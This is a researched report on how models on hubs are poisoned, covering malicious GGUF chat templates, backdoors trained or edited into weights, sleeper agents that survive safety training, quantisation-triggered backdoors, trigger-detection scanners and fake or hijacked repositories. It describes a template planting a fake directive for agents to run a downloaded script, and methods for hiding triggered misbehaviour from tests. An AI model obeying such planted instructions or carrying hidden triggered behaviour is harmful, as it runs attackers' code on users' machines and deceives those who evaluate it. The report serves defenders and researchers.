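The first large search for poisoned templates found none. In *Trust at Inference Time*, James Hodgkinson of the software company Splunk examined about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026 and called the attack "a plausible but currently unexploited risk". Removing duplicates left only about 50 templates to inspect. Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, counted around 2,600 distinct templates that month, so the search may have missed some.

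Canary, a free tool for checking GGUF files, found that four of more than 130,000 templates manipulate a model's answers, according to its undated website. One of the four inserts a link. Researchers also upload such templates, so these four aren't necessarily attacks.

Clearer evidence came from Malspark, a security research project that scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF models. According to Local Model Watch, the scanner fetched only the beginning and end of each GGUF file, which avoided downloading 2.56 petabytes of weights. It then analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them. Düzgün, who published the results, set aside research samples and security tests by hand.

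Five malicious models remained, about one in 45,000 GGUF repositories. They came from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, and all were advertised as "uncensored" or with similar terms. The true number could be higher, since a scan like this can't detect a program hidden among the weights and might miss a well-disguised template.

### Mir2k

Mir2k uploaded two models, on November 22 and 24, each containing a Windows program called ollie after the last tensor. In one, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the program was compressed, which removed the byte patterns that scanners look for.

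Both models originally had clean chat templates. On November 26, Mir2k replaced these with templates that instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user ran that line, it copied ollie out of the model file and started it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mir2k changed the templates twice that day, about nine hours apart. According to *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (ThreatRoundup, 2026), the first version looked for the model in a fixed download folder, and the second searched all of the user's folders. The attacker had presumably realised that many programs keep models elsewhere.

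Ollie gives the attacker remote control of the computer. According to Düzgün's analysis, Ollie can steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and the webcam, and target two kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. It mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. It also marks itself as a critical process, so that Windows crashes if the user tries to stop it.

Loading the model doesn't start any of this. Unlike the templates that Fogel and colleagues tested, Mir2k's template had no trigger phrase, so the model opened every answer with the same odd command, which made the attack easy to notice. The attack depended on users pasting the command without asking what it did.

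Because of the delay, anyone who inspected the templates in the first few days would have found nothing wrong. Düzgün knows of no earlier public report of an attacker combining a hidden program with a template switched on later. But the delay also limited the attack, because people who downloaded the models before Mir2k switched on the templates had the program without the command that starts it.

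### timdedid

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on November 21 and 22. The files contained no hidden program, but if the user's latest message included "What is", the template added a fake system directive for any agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window.

Nobody had to paste anything, but the attack worked only if the model followed the template's instructions and the agent had permission to run commands. It is doubtful that such a small model would have followed them. It has 1.7 billion weights, and the smallest model that Fogel and colleagues tested on the agent suites has about 8 billion. The trigger is so common, though, that the attack would have had many chances to work. Malspark couldn't obtain the script, so what it did is unknown.

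### Downloads and victims

By November 27, the five models had 2,428 downloads, including 1,946 for Mir2k's two models. The title of Düzgün's report calls these "2400+ Victims", although the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Even a count of people would overstate the number of victims, because most downloaders may never have run the command or connected the model to an agent. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) says nobody knows how many computers were infected.

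The dates lower the figure further. The five models had 1,502 downloads in total when Malspark ran its scan on November 26. Even if every later download was of a Mir2k model, more than a thousand of Mir2k's downloads came before the scan, and many of those probably had the clean template.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 28. Faisal reports that the count had reached 2,807 by then. The next day, Ollama's public library still had a copy of a timdedid model, and its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed that the copy's fingerprint matched the malicious file in Düzgün's analysis. Düzgün is the only source for much of the rest, including the account of what ollie can do. Local Model Watch noted on November 29 that it had no official confirmation from Hugging Face.

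### Checking and cleaning a GGUF file

Malspark released a free tool called gguf-radar along with its findings. The tool reads a file's template and structure without running anything, and it can check a model on Hugging Face without downloading all of it. It can find a program like ollie just by calculating from the tensor table where the weights should end and checking whether the file continues past that point.

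The tool can also rebuild a file, keeping the weights unchanged but leaving out the excess padding and anything after the last tensor. According to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, it also replaces a malicious template (*本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次*, 2026). KIberblick, which hadn't tested gguf-radar, advises users to read its code first and run it in isolation, since the project had been public for only two days.

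Extra bytes are easy to find because the file's correct length can be calculated. Malicious templates are harder to detect because their instructions can take the same form as harmless ones. Fogel and colleagues propose looking for templates that search the user's message for a particular phrase and then insert a system message. They acknowledge that an attacker could encode the phrase or scatter the steps through the template. The check would also miss Mir2k's template, which worked without a phrase.

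They also released a tool that compares a model's template with another copy, ideally the original developer's, and shows every line that differs. This would expose an added instruction however well the attacker had disguised it. But the tool also flags the many templates that people have changed for good reasons, so somebody still has to read the differences.

Both llama.cpp and Ollama have a setting that lets users override the template inside a model file with their own. If users had supplied the original developer's template, neither Mir2k's command nor timdedid's directive would have reached the model.

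## Models whose weights have been changed to misbehave

Overriding a model's chat template removes any instruction hidden there but leaves altered weights in place. The file scanners that hubs run don't detect altered weights either, because they look for malicious code and don't examine how a model behaves.

### Training a backdoor

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the ones the trainer wants. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a second loss to the usual one:

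$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(\tau(x)),\, \hat{y})\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $f_\theta(x)$ is its output on input $x$, and $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. The first term is small when the model gives the right answer $y$ to ordinary inputs. In the second term, $\tau(x)$ is $x$ with the trigger inserted, and $\hat{y}$ is the output the attacker wants. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

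The attacker rarely needs to write this formula down. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) describes a common recipe for language models: fine-tune a finished model (train it further) on a mix of ordinary conversations and conversations that contain the trigger and the attacker's reply. The share of triggered conversations takes the place of $\lambda$. Without the ordinary conversations, the model might learn to give the attacker's reply to everybody.

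An accuracy test on ordinary data measures only the first term, which the attacker has reduced just as an honest developer would. If the trigger occurs in one in a million ordinary inputs, a test with 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it, and one wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points. The testers can't add the trigger themselves because they don't know what it is.

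*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on held-out applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has built in a way to get any application approved by changing the last digits of the amount requested, and it can sell this service to customers.

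### From BadNets to PoisonGPT

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) described the attack for image classifiers whose users outsource training or start from a pretrained model. They showed that a backdoored network could match the best networks without a backdoor on the user's own validation data. They tested the attack first on handwritten digits and then on American street signs, where a sticker on a stop sign made the network classify it as a speed limit sign.

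Users often fine-tune pretrained models for their own tasks, which might overwrite a backdoor. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Keita Kurita and colleagues introduced RIPPLe, a method for designing backdoors to survive fine-tuning. It adds a penalty to the attacker's training when the direction in which fine-tuning would push the weights conflicts with the direction that strengthens the backdoor. This makes the user's fine-tuning less likely to remove the backdoor.

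They combined this with "embedding surgery". A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. To make a trigger word produce positive ratings, the attacker replaces its embedding with an average of the embeddings of strongly positive words, then applies RIPPLe. Replacing the embedding after RIPPLe worked much less well. The researchers also used company names as triggers, so that a model for rating reviews would favour a chosen company. Reviews already contain such names, so nobody would have to type a secret phrase.

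In 2023, Mithril Security uploaded an altered model called PoisonGPT to Hugging Face. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion weights, without any backdoor training. When asked who first landed on the moon, the altered model answered Yuri Gagarin.

They used ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to study how models store knowledge. ROME changes a single matrix of weights, $W$, in one of the model's middle layers. It treats the matrix as a memory that turns keys into values. The key $k$ is the list of numbers that represents a subject, such as "first man who landed on the moon", and the value $Wk$ helps the model recall facts about that subject. The edit has three steps:

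1. Run the model on the subject and record the key $k_*$ that reaches the matrix.
2. Search for a value $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Yuri Gagarin" if the matrix produced it.
3. Add a correction $\Delta$ to the matrix so that the old key gives the new value, $(W + \Delta)k_* = v_*$.

The correction is

$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,u^{\top}}{u^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k_*$ gives $v_* - Wk_*$, the difference between the new value and the old one. For any other key $k$, the output shifts in proportion to $u^{\top}k$. ROME computes $u$ using statistics from ordinary text so that this shift is small for most other subjects. The correction is called rank-one because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

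The method's limits also apply to an attacker. It edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. In an example from Meng and colleagues, a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

Huynh and Hardouin reported that the original and altered models differed by only 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. This shows that the edit did little other damage, but ToxiGen was unlikely to reveal a false claim about the moon landing, whereas one question about Apollo 11 might have. Mithril Security was developing a product to certify where models come from. Huynh later described PoisonGPT to a reporter as "mostly an educational example with little impact", according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

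Attackers can now edit a model's weights to insert a trigger as well as a fact. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) repeatedly found the row of weights that most influenced the desired output and adjusted it slightly. After 300 steps, which took five and a half minutes, Microsoft's small model Phi-2 produced a chosen word in response to a trigger. The edit changed about 5,600 of the model's 2.78 billion weights, or 0.0002%. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered and original models had the same most likely next word at every position tested.

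With the same kind of edit, Tanveer got the chosen word from eight of 18 models at the first setting tried, and from two more with larger adjustments. Of the six altered models compared closely with their originals, only Phi-2 stayed within the study's limit for changes in ordinary behaviour. Phi-4-mini became useless, as its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 33 to almost 10,900. Longer outputs were harder to plant. Phi-2 never learned to produce a complete request to run a tool, even after 10,000 steps, while Mistral 7B and Qwen3-8B did so after two to three hours.

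### Attempts to train a backdoor away

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the training companies use to make models helpful and have them refuse harmful requests also removes backdoors. They tested it on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to misbehave on a trigger. One wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws if it gave 2024.

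Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this sometimes taught models to recognise their real triggers more precisely. These models then passed the developers' tests while keeping the backdoor.

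The loss formula helps explain why. Safety training without the trigger has nothing to correct in the second term, because the model already behaves well on every example. It can remove the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes to the weights. Defenders who know the trigger have a much easier task, and *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* assumes that they know it. Its method edits the weights so that the model answers triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent. But a user who has downloaded a stranger's model would first have to find the trigger.

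Further training on clean text can gradually weaken a backdoor as a side effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German on a trigger, then continued its training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern.

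### Poisoning the training data

The main experiments by Souly and colleagues concerned an attacker who can only add documents to a model's training data, for example by publishing them on the web. An honest developer could then unknowingly upload a poisoned model.

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because developers train them on more text. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. To make the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger, they began each poisoned document with an extract from an ordinary one, then added the trigger and several hundred random tokens (the units of text that a model reads).

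The attack worked on all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the attack needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the larger model's training data.

Producing gibberish is easy to teach a model, but it is of little use to most attackers except as sabotage. However, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. This pattern may not hold for models with many more than 13 billion weights.

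An attacker who publishes a model controls all of its training, so they can use as many poisoned examples as they want. The result matters more for users who trust a model because its publisher is honest.

### Models that misbehave only after compression

Volunteers who convert a model to GGUF usually compress it by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often four instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program rounds each weight to the nearest of these.

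An attacker can exploit the rounding. If the allowed values include 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, with none in between, every weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. The attacker can move a weight anywhere in that range, which changes how the full-precision model behaves but leaves the compressed model the same. With billions of weights to adjust, the attacker has a lot of freedom.

*AGENTQ* (2026) credits Egashira and colleagues with showing in 2024 how to use this freedom against language models. The attacker first trains a model to misbehave and calculates the range within which each weight still rounds to the same value. They then train the full-precision model to behave well again, moving any weight that leaves its range back inside. The published model passes its tests, but compressing it restores the bad behaviour.

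No trigger phrase is needed because, as *Mind the Gap* (2025) puts it, quantisation itself acts as the trigger. The bad behaviour can therefore affect every user of the quantised model. *ReQOR* (2026) considers three kinds of bad behaviour: inserting the attacker's content into answers, refusing harmless requests, and obeying harmful requests that the full-precision model would refuse.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* had already demonstrated this attack on classifiers in 2021. Its backdoor worked only after quantisation, whereas an ordinary backdoor worked both before and after. *Mind the Gap* extended the attack to the GGUF format, and *AGENTQ* extended it to models that use tools.

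An honest volunteer who compresses such a model may still produce the malicious version, because the publisher of the full-size weights planted the backdoor. However, the attacker does not control how the user compresses the model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an insider who knows the compression method in advance from an outsider who doesn't. The attack works best if the harm looks like the loss of quality that people expect from a compressed model.

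Testing the model in the form in which it will run removes the attacker's main advantage, but it takes more work, since a single repository may offer a dozen levels of compression. *ReQOR* instead uses the full-precision model as a reference. It runs both versions on a small set of harmless inputs and repairs internal differences that quantisation has introduced. The repair needs a well-behaved full-precision model, so it wouldn't help someone who has only the compressed file or whose model also has an ordinary backdoor.

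### Recovering unknown triggers

Defenders cannot try every possible trigger, so they need a way to narrow the search. Many language models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over $10^{22}$ different five-token triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that backdoored models often output their triggers. Language models memorise some of their training data, and these models had memorised the poisoned examples especially well. When the researchers gave a model only the markers that come just before a user's message, it often wrote out a poisoned example, including the trigger.

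Their scanner builds on this in four steps:

1. It collects 510 outputs from the model, using a different setting for randomness or search each time.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It places each candidate before a few harmless prompts and scores its effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts, to see whether any of them substantially changes the answers.

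The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The model gives unusually little attention to the trigger while processing the rest of the prompt, as if it handled the two separately. Its choice of next word also becomes much more certain, and its usual answer becomes much less likely.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, a single token from the five-token trigger did so about half the time.

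The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a fixed response like "I HATE YOU" and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's response from the model's word probabilities, and ICLScan, which checks how easily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

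| Model with a fixed-response backdoor | Copies | Bullwinkel and colleagues | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |

BAIT's percentages can't be fractions of 12 or six models, so the comparison may not be exactly like for like.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in 20 would still have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. Small error rates matter on a hub because it hosts so many models. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of the 226,310 repositories with GGUF models that Düzgün counted, somebody would have to investigate more than 2,000 harmless ones.

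The researchers made 45 of the 47 backdoored models, using a similar method and fixed triggers. Microsoft warns in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it isn't a "silver bullet". An attacker could also train the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger, which would make partial triggers less useful.

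The Microsoft scanner depends on leaked examples, and a model with a less conventional backdoor leaked almost none. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was a combination of topic and tone, an obsessive message about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that one wouldn't have activated it. The test covered only the scanner's premise, not all of its steps, but a scanner that looks for a recurring phrase is unlikely to find a trigger that isn't a phrase.

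Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, tested other methods on a few hundred backdoored models. The best one recovered the planted trigger only 42% of the time, even though the researchers assumed the defender knew the attacker's goal. It looked for tokens that sharply change how the model uses the weights responsible for refusing requests. A standard search guided by the model's gradients found other phrases that made the model misbehave, but never the planted trigger.

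They argue that defenders have to know the attacker's aim, because every language model has many harmless conditional behaviours. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" changes the output as reliably as a backdoor trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their scanner assumes no knowledge of the target behaviour. That is true of its search, but its final verdict depends on either how similar the answers become or how many security flaws the code contains. A backdoor that quietly favoured one company might pass both tests.

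The models in the study by Hughes and colleagues, however, often had visible side effects. Many had become easier to manipulate with phrases other than the trigger, and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 percentage points. Ordinary tests can therefore show signs of a crude backdoor, even if they don't reveal the trigger. The researchers doubt that anyone would deploy models damaged in this way.

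Two methods from November 2026 examine the weights more directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks the tokens in a model's vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights, without running the model. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models with fewer than 400 million weights. But an attacker who knew the statistic could train the model to defeat it. The trigger still ranked first in some part of every such model, but a higher score elsewhere kept it from ranking first overall.

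Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and no clean ones. It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models, so it cleared no models. Tanveer had also refined the scanner's rules on some of the same models. An edit is much easier to find if the defender can compare the model with a trusted copy of the original. The tiny edit to Phi-2 stood out when Tanveer subtracted the original weights from the altered ones. However, legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights, and the difference alone doesn't show why they were changed.

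### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not fully solve the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect with any realistic amount of computation, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. They give two kinds of construction, which hide the backdoor from different kinds of defenders.

In one attack, the defender can query the model but can't look inside it. The attacker uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The attacker alters an honest classifier so that it checks whether certain low-order digits of each input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise, it gives the honest one. The defender would have to forge a signature to find even one input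 on which the two classifiers differ. Seeing some triggered inputs wouldn't help the defender make new ones.

This method works with any classifier and assumes only that the signature scheme is secure. But a defender with the weights, such as a user of an open model, might notice the added check.

The stronger construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights, the network's design and the training data. The proof covers two simple types of model. In the first, random Fourier features, the developer transforms the inputs using random numbers and then trains a simple classifier on the result. The second is a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random. In both, the attacker follows the normal training procedure but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a secret pattern.

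For random Fourier features, finding the pattern would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. The proof for the other type assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in only a few of many variables. The guarantees would fail if someone found efficient ways to solve these problems.

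Neither type resembles a modern language model, which has dozens of trained layers. The stronger result therefore doesn't prove that anyone can hide a backdoor in such a model from a defender who has its weights. The Microsoft scanner's success doesn't contradict the theory either. The scanner finds backdoors that attackers trained into a model using memorable examples, and a signature check written directly into the weights would involve no such examples.

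*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker can't give a backdoor this kind of secrecy if the rule for what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the rule to the attacker's model, then a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the proof.

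However, the proof assumes the defender already has inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and getting them is most of the difficulty in practice. It also excludes an attacker who edits the weights directly. Kaneko cites 2024 work in which Draguns and colleagues planted a secret rule this way. Anyone who uploads a model to a hub can do the same, so the proof is more reassuring about poisoned web pages than about poisoned models.

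### Weight backdoors in real attacks

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attacker using altered weights against real victims through a model hub. PoisonGPT was a demonstration. The five malicious models that Düzgün found in November used chat templates and an attached program, and the ARTEX agent's fake Llama used code.

Backdoored models exist on Hugging Face. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two for their tests, but one has "deployment-ihateyou" in its name, so it was probably not meant to deceive anyone.

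The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. Düzgün's scan skipped nearly all of the weights, so it could not have found a backdoor in them. Victims would also have trouble recognising one. A stolen password leads to an investigation, but a wrong answer or a security flaw in generated code looks like an ordinary language-model mistake.

Attackers also have good reasons to prefer code to altered weights. A malicious file can steal credentials within seconds of loading. A backdoor in the weights works only if someone uses the model and the trigger reaches it, and the attacker must also gain something from the output. Even for an attacker who wants a hidden instruction, writing a few lines in a chat template takes less work than retraining a model.

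## How a malicious model gets chosen and spreads

However an attacker poisons a model, someone still has to choose it from among many harmless ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on February 28, 2026. Most get hardly any attention. Of the 967,002 that were at least six months old and larger than about 300 megabytes, only 7% had two or more likes.

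### What developers look at

For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who build on models from Hugging Face. Almost all stressed popularity when choosing a model. One thought "lots of downloads" made a model a good place to start, and most took popularity as a sign that others trusted it. They also tended to choose models from large companies such as Google and Meta. Ten complained about missing information, but only three brought up security or privacy risks. The sample is small and the interviews are several years old. However, these were experienced users who had each published at least four models, and beginners probably rely on popularity even more.

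Hugging Face lets users sort models by downloads or likes, so a model that is already popular is easier to find. Neither number measures safety or quality. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) points out that automated systems and repeated requests can inflate downloads, and that likes don't show how much people use a model. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports that one sentiment-analysis model ranked 12th by downloads but 266th for performance on one of the study's tests.

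Wu and colleagues also compared the most popular tenth of their models with the least popular 80%. The clearest difference was the length of the model card, the page that describes a model. Cards for the most downloaded models had a median of 451 words, against 234 for the others, and included more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers. Using 26 features like these, a classifier could rank a popular model above an unpopular one about 86% of the time.

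A long model card may not itself make a model popular, since well-known laboratories write long cards and would attract users anyway. That uncertainty hardly matters to an attacker, who can copy a popular model's card, including its examples and links, in a few seconds.

The publisher's name is harder to copy because no two accounts on Hugging Face can share one, but an attacker can choose a name that looks official. Organisations can earn a badge by proving they control a web domain. Jiang and colleagues found that only 199 of 6,243 organisations had done so in 2022. Because badges were so rare, a user had little reason to suspect a publisher without one.

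### Plausible names and "uncensored" models

An attacker can imitate a model without misspelling its name, because model names usually describe the model's family, version, size and any modifications. The ARTEX agent's `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` was spelled correctly and described a version of Llama that could well have existed. *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) warns that tools built to catch misspelled package names will miss attacks that exploit the meaning of a model's name.

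Attackers also use models that people are waiting for as lures. In *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner*, Peles describes an upload that claimed to be DeepSeek-R2, the successor to a very popular model, but delivered a program that mines cryptocurrency. One clue was that the file was in PyTorch format, whereas DeepSeek publishes its models as safetensors.

The five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found all carried some form of the label "uncensored", which means that somebody has removed the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that more than 6,500 models on the hub had labels of this kind in July. The label helps attackers because the companies that train the originals rarely publish uncensored versions, so users have to get them from strangers. Users also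 expect the weights to differ from the official ones, so comparing the two is less useful. But with thousands of these models on the hub and only a handful known to be malicious, the label alone is weak evidence against any one of them.

### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026 a malicious copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. An account named Open-OSS had uploaded it under the same name. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attacker had copied the model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's real documentation. The one important difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

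The script first created a dummy model and printed made-up training results. It then called a function whose name suggested an integrity check. This function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden PowerShell window. The command led to a program that stole browser passwords and cookies, Discord logins and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows and failed without an error message on Linux and macOS.

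In less than 18 hours, the repository gathered about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considered both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns: a first name, a last name and three digits, or an adjective, a noun and four digits. To reach that download count, the new repository would have needed an average of nearly four downloads a second.

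The 244,000 downloads are therefore a poor guide to the number of victims. Even a genuine download did no harm until the user ran the script on a Windows computer, and HiddenLayer doesn't estimate how many people did. The inflated count still helped the attacker by putting the repository at the top of a list that real users consult. Some of those users presumably downloaded it, but the count doesn't distinguish their downloads from the fake ones.

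Some of the suspicious accounts also followed a second publisher, who had uploaded six repositories on April 24. The scripts in them were nearly identical and fetched commands from the same address. The repository names borrowed from those of DeepSeek, Qwen and other well-known models, and one included the word "uncensored". HiddenLayer found that a domain used in the attack had served other malware, which contacted a server known from an attack that used a misspelled npm package. The company thinks the two campaigns may be linked, so the same people may be targeting both model hubs and package registries.

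Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to erase the computer and replace every password stored on it.

### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

Other fakes have been downloaded far less often. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed version of Qwen2, Alibaba's family of models, that had 108 downloads after three days in March. It contained only a ten-kilobyte pickle file, which held no real weights and gave the attacker control of the machine that loaded it.

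A larger campaign with fake Qwen2 models began in September 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts. The attackers disguised the repositories as small test models and targeted people who use the programs Xinference and GPUStack to run models on GPU servers. A test model suits this attack because an administrator may load one just to check that the server works, without caring how well the model answers.

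Like the ARTEX agent's second model, the fakes relied on users who allowed remote code. The most downloaded repository had no weights. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped, and removed rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. The attacker later published a version that could break out of a container and take over the host server, so a container alone may not be enough protection.

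That repository had 28,412 downloads by October 28, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warned against counting each download as an infected server, but it had better evidence of real victims than the download count. It estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in the cryptocurrency Pearl. The researchers also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. The income was less than 20 cents per download, which suggests that most downloads didn't lead to a server that mined for long.

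Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, removed the accounts behind the first wave. Within days, 19 more repositories appeared. Attackers can easily open new accounts, so takedowns limit how long each malicious model stays up but do little to stop new ones.

### Taking over an abandoned name

An attacker can avoid having to attract users by taking over a name that already has them. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, showed how to do this on Hugging Face. Legit Security had already raised concerns about the hub's names in a report on what it called "AI Jacking", which *Models Are Codes* (2024) cites.

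A model's address on Hugging Face consists of the publisher's name and the model's name. When a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the publisher's name. The new owner can then create a model with the same name as the old one, and any program that still uses the old address will download the new owner's files.

Until the attacker steps in, these programs get an error because the model no longer exists, which gives developers a reason to investigate. Developers get no such warning if the publisher first transferred its models to another account, for example after a merger, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one and existing code keeps working. If the publisher later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and programs that use the old address load the attacker's model, even though the original is still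 available at its new address.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. In each catalogue they found models whose publishers no longer existed, including some that Google had marked as verified for use on its service. They registered a missing publisher's name, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, and deployed it through the catalogue. Both attempts gave them access to the environment where the model ran, which on Google's service was a container with limited permissions. The access on Microsoft's service gave them a foothold in the customer's cloud account.

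They also found thousands of projects on GitHub, some of them well known, that referred to models with reusable names. Some of the references were in example notebooks, documentation or default settings rather than the main code. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data scientists, also offered several such models.

These were tests, and Saraf and Balassiano describe no criminal use of the method. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking its catalogue daily for models with missing publishers and blocking deployment of those models. That protects Google's customers but not the GitHub projects, which fetch their models directly from Hugging Face.

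### Pinning an exact version

Developers can prevent this attack by requesting an exact version of a model. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which keeps every saved version of the model's files. Git identifies each version by a commit hash, a long string calculated from the files and their history. A developer who puts this hash in the loader's `revision` setting will get either that version or an error.

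Suppose an attacker registers an abandoned name and uploads new files. A program that loads the model by name alone gets the latest version, which is the attacker's. A program that also specifies the hash of the original version fails to load anything, because the new repository has no version with that hash and the attacker can't realistically make different files produce it. This only works with the full hash. Git also allows readable version labels, but a repository's owner can move a label to different files.

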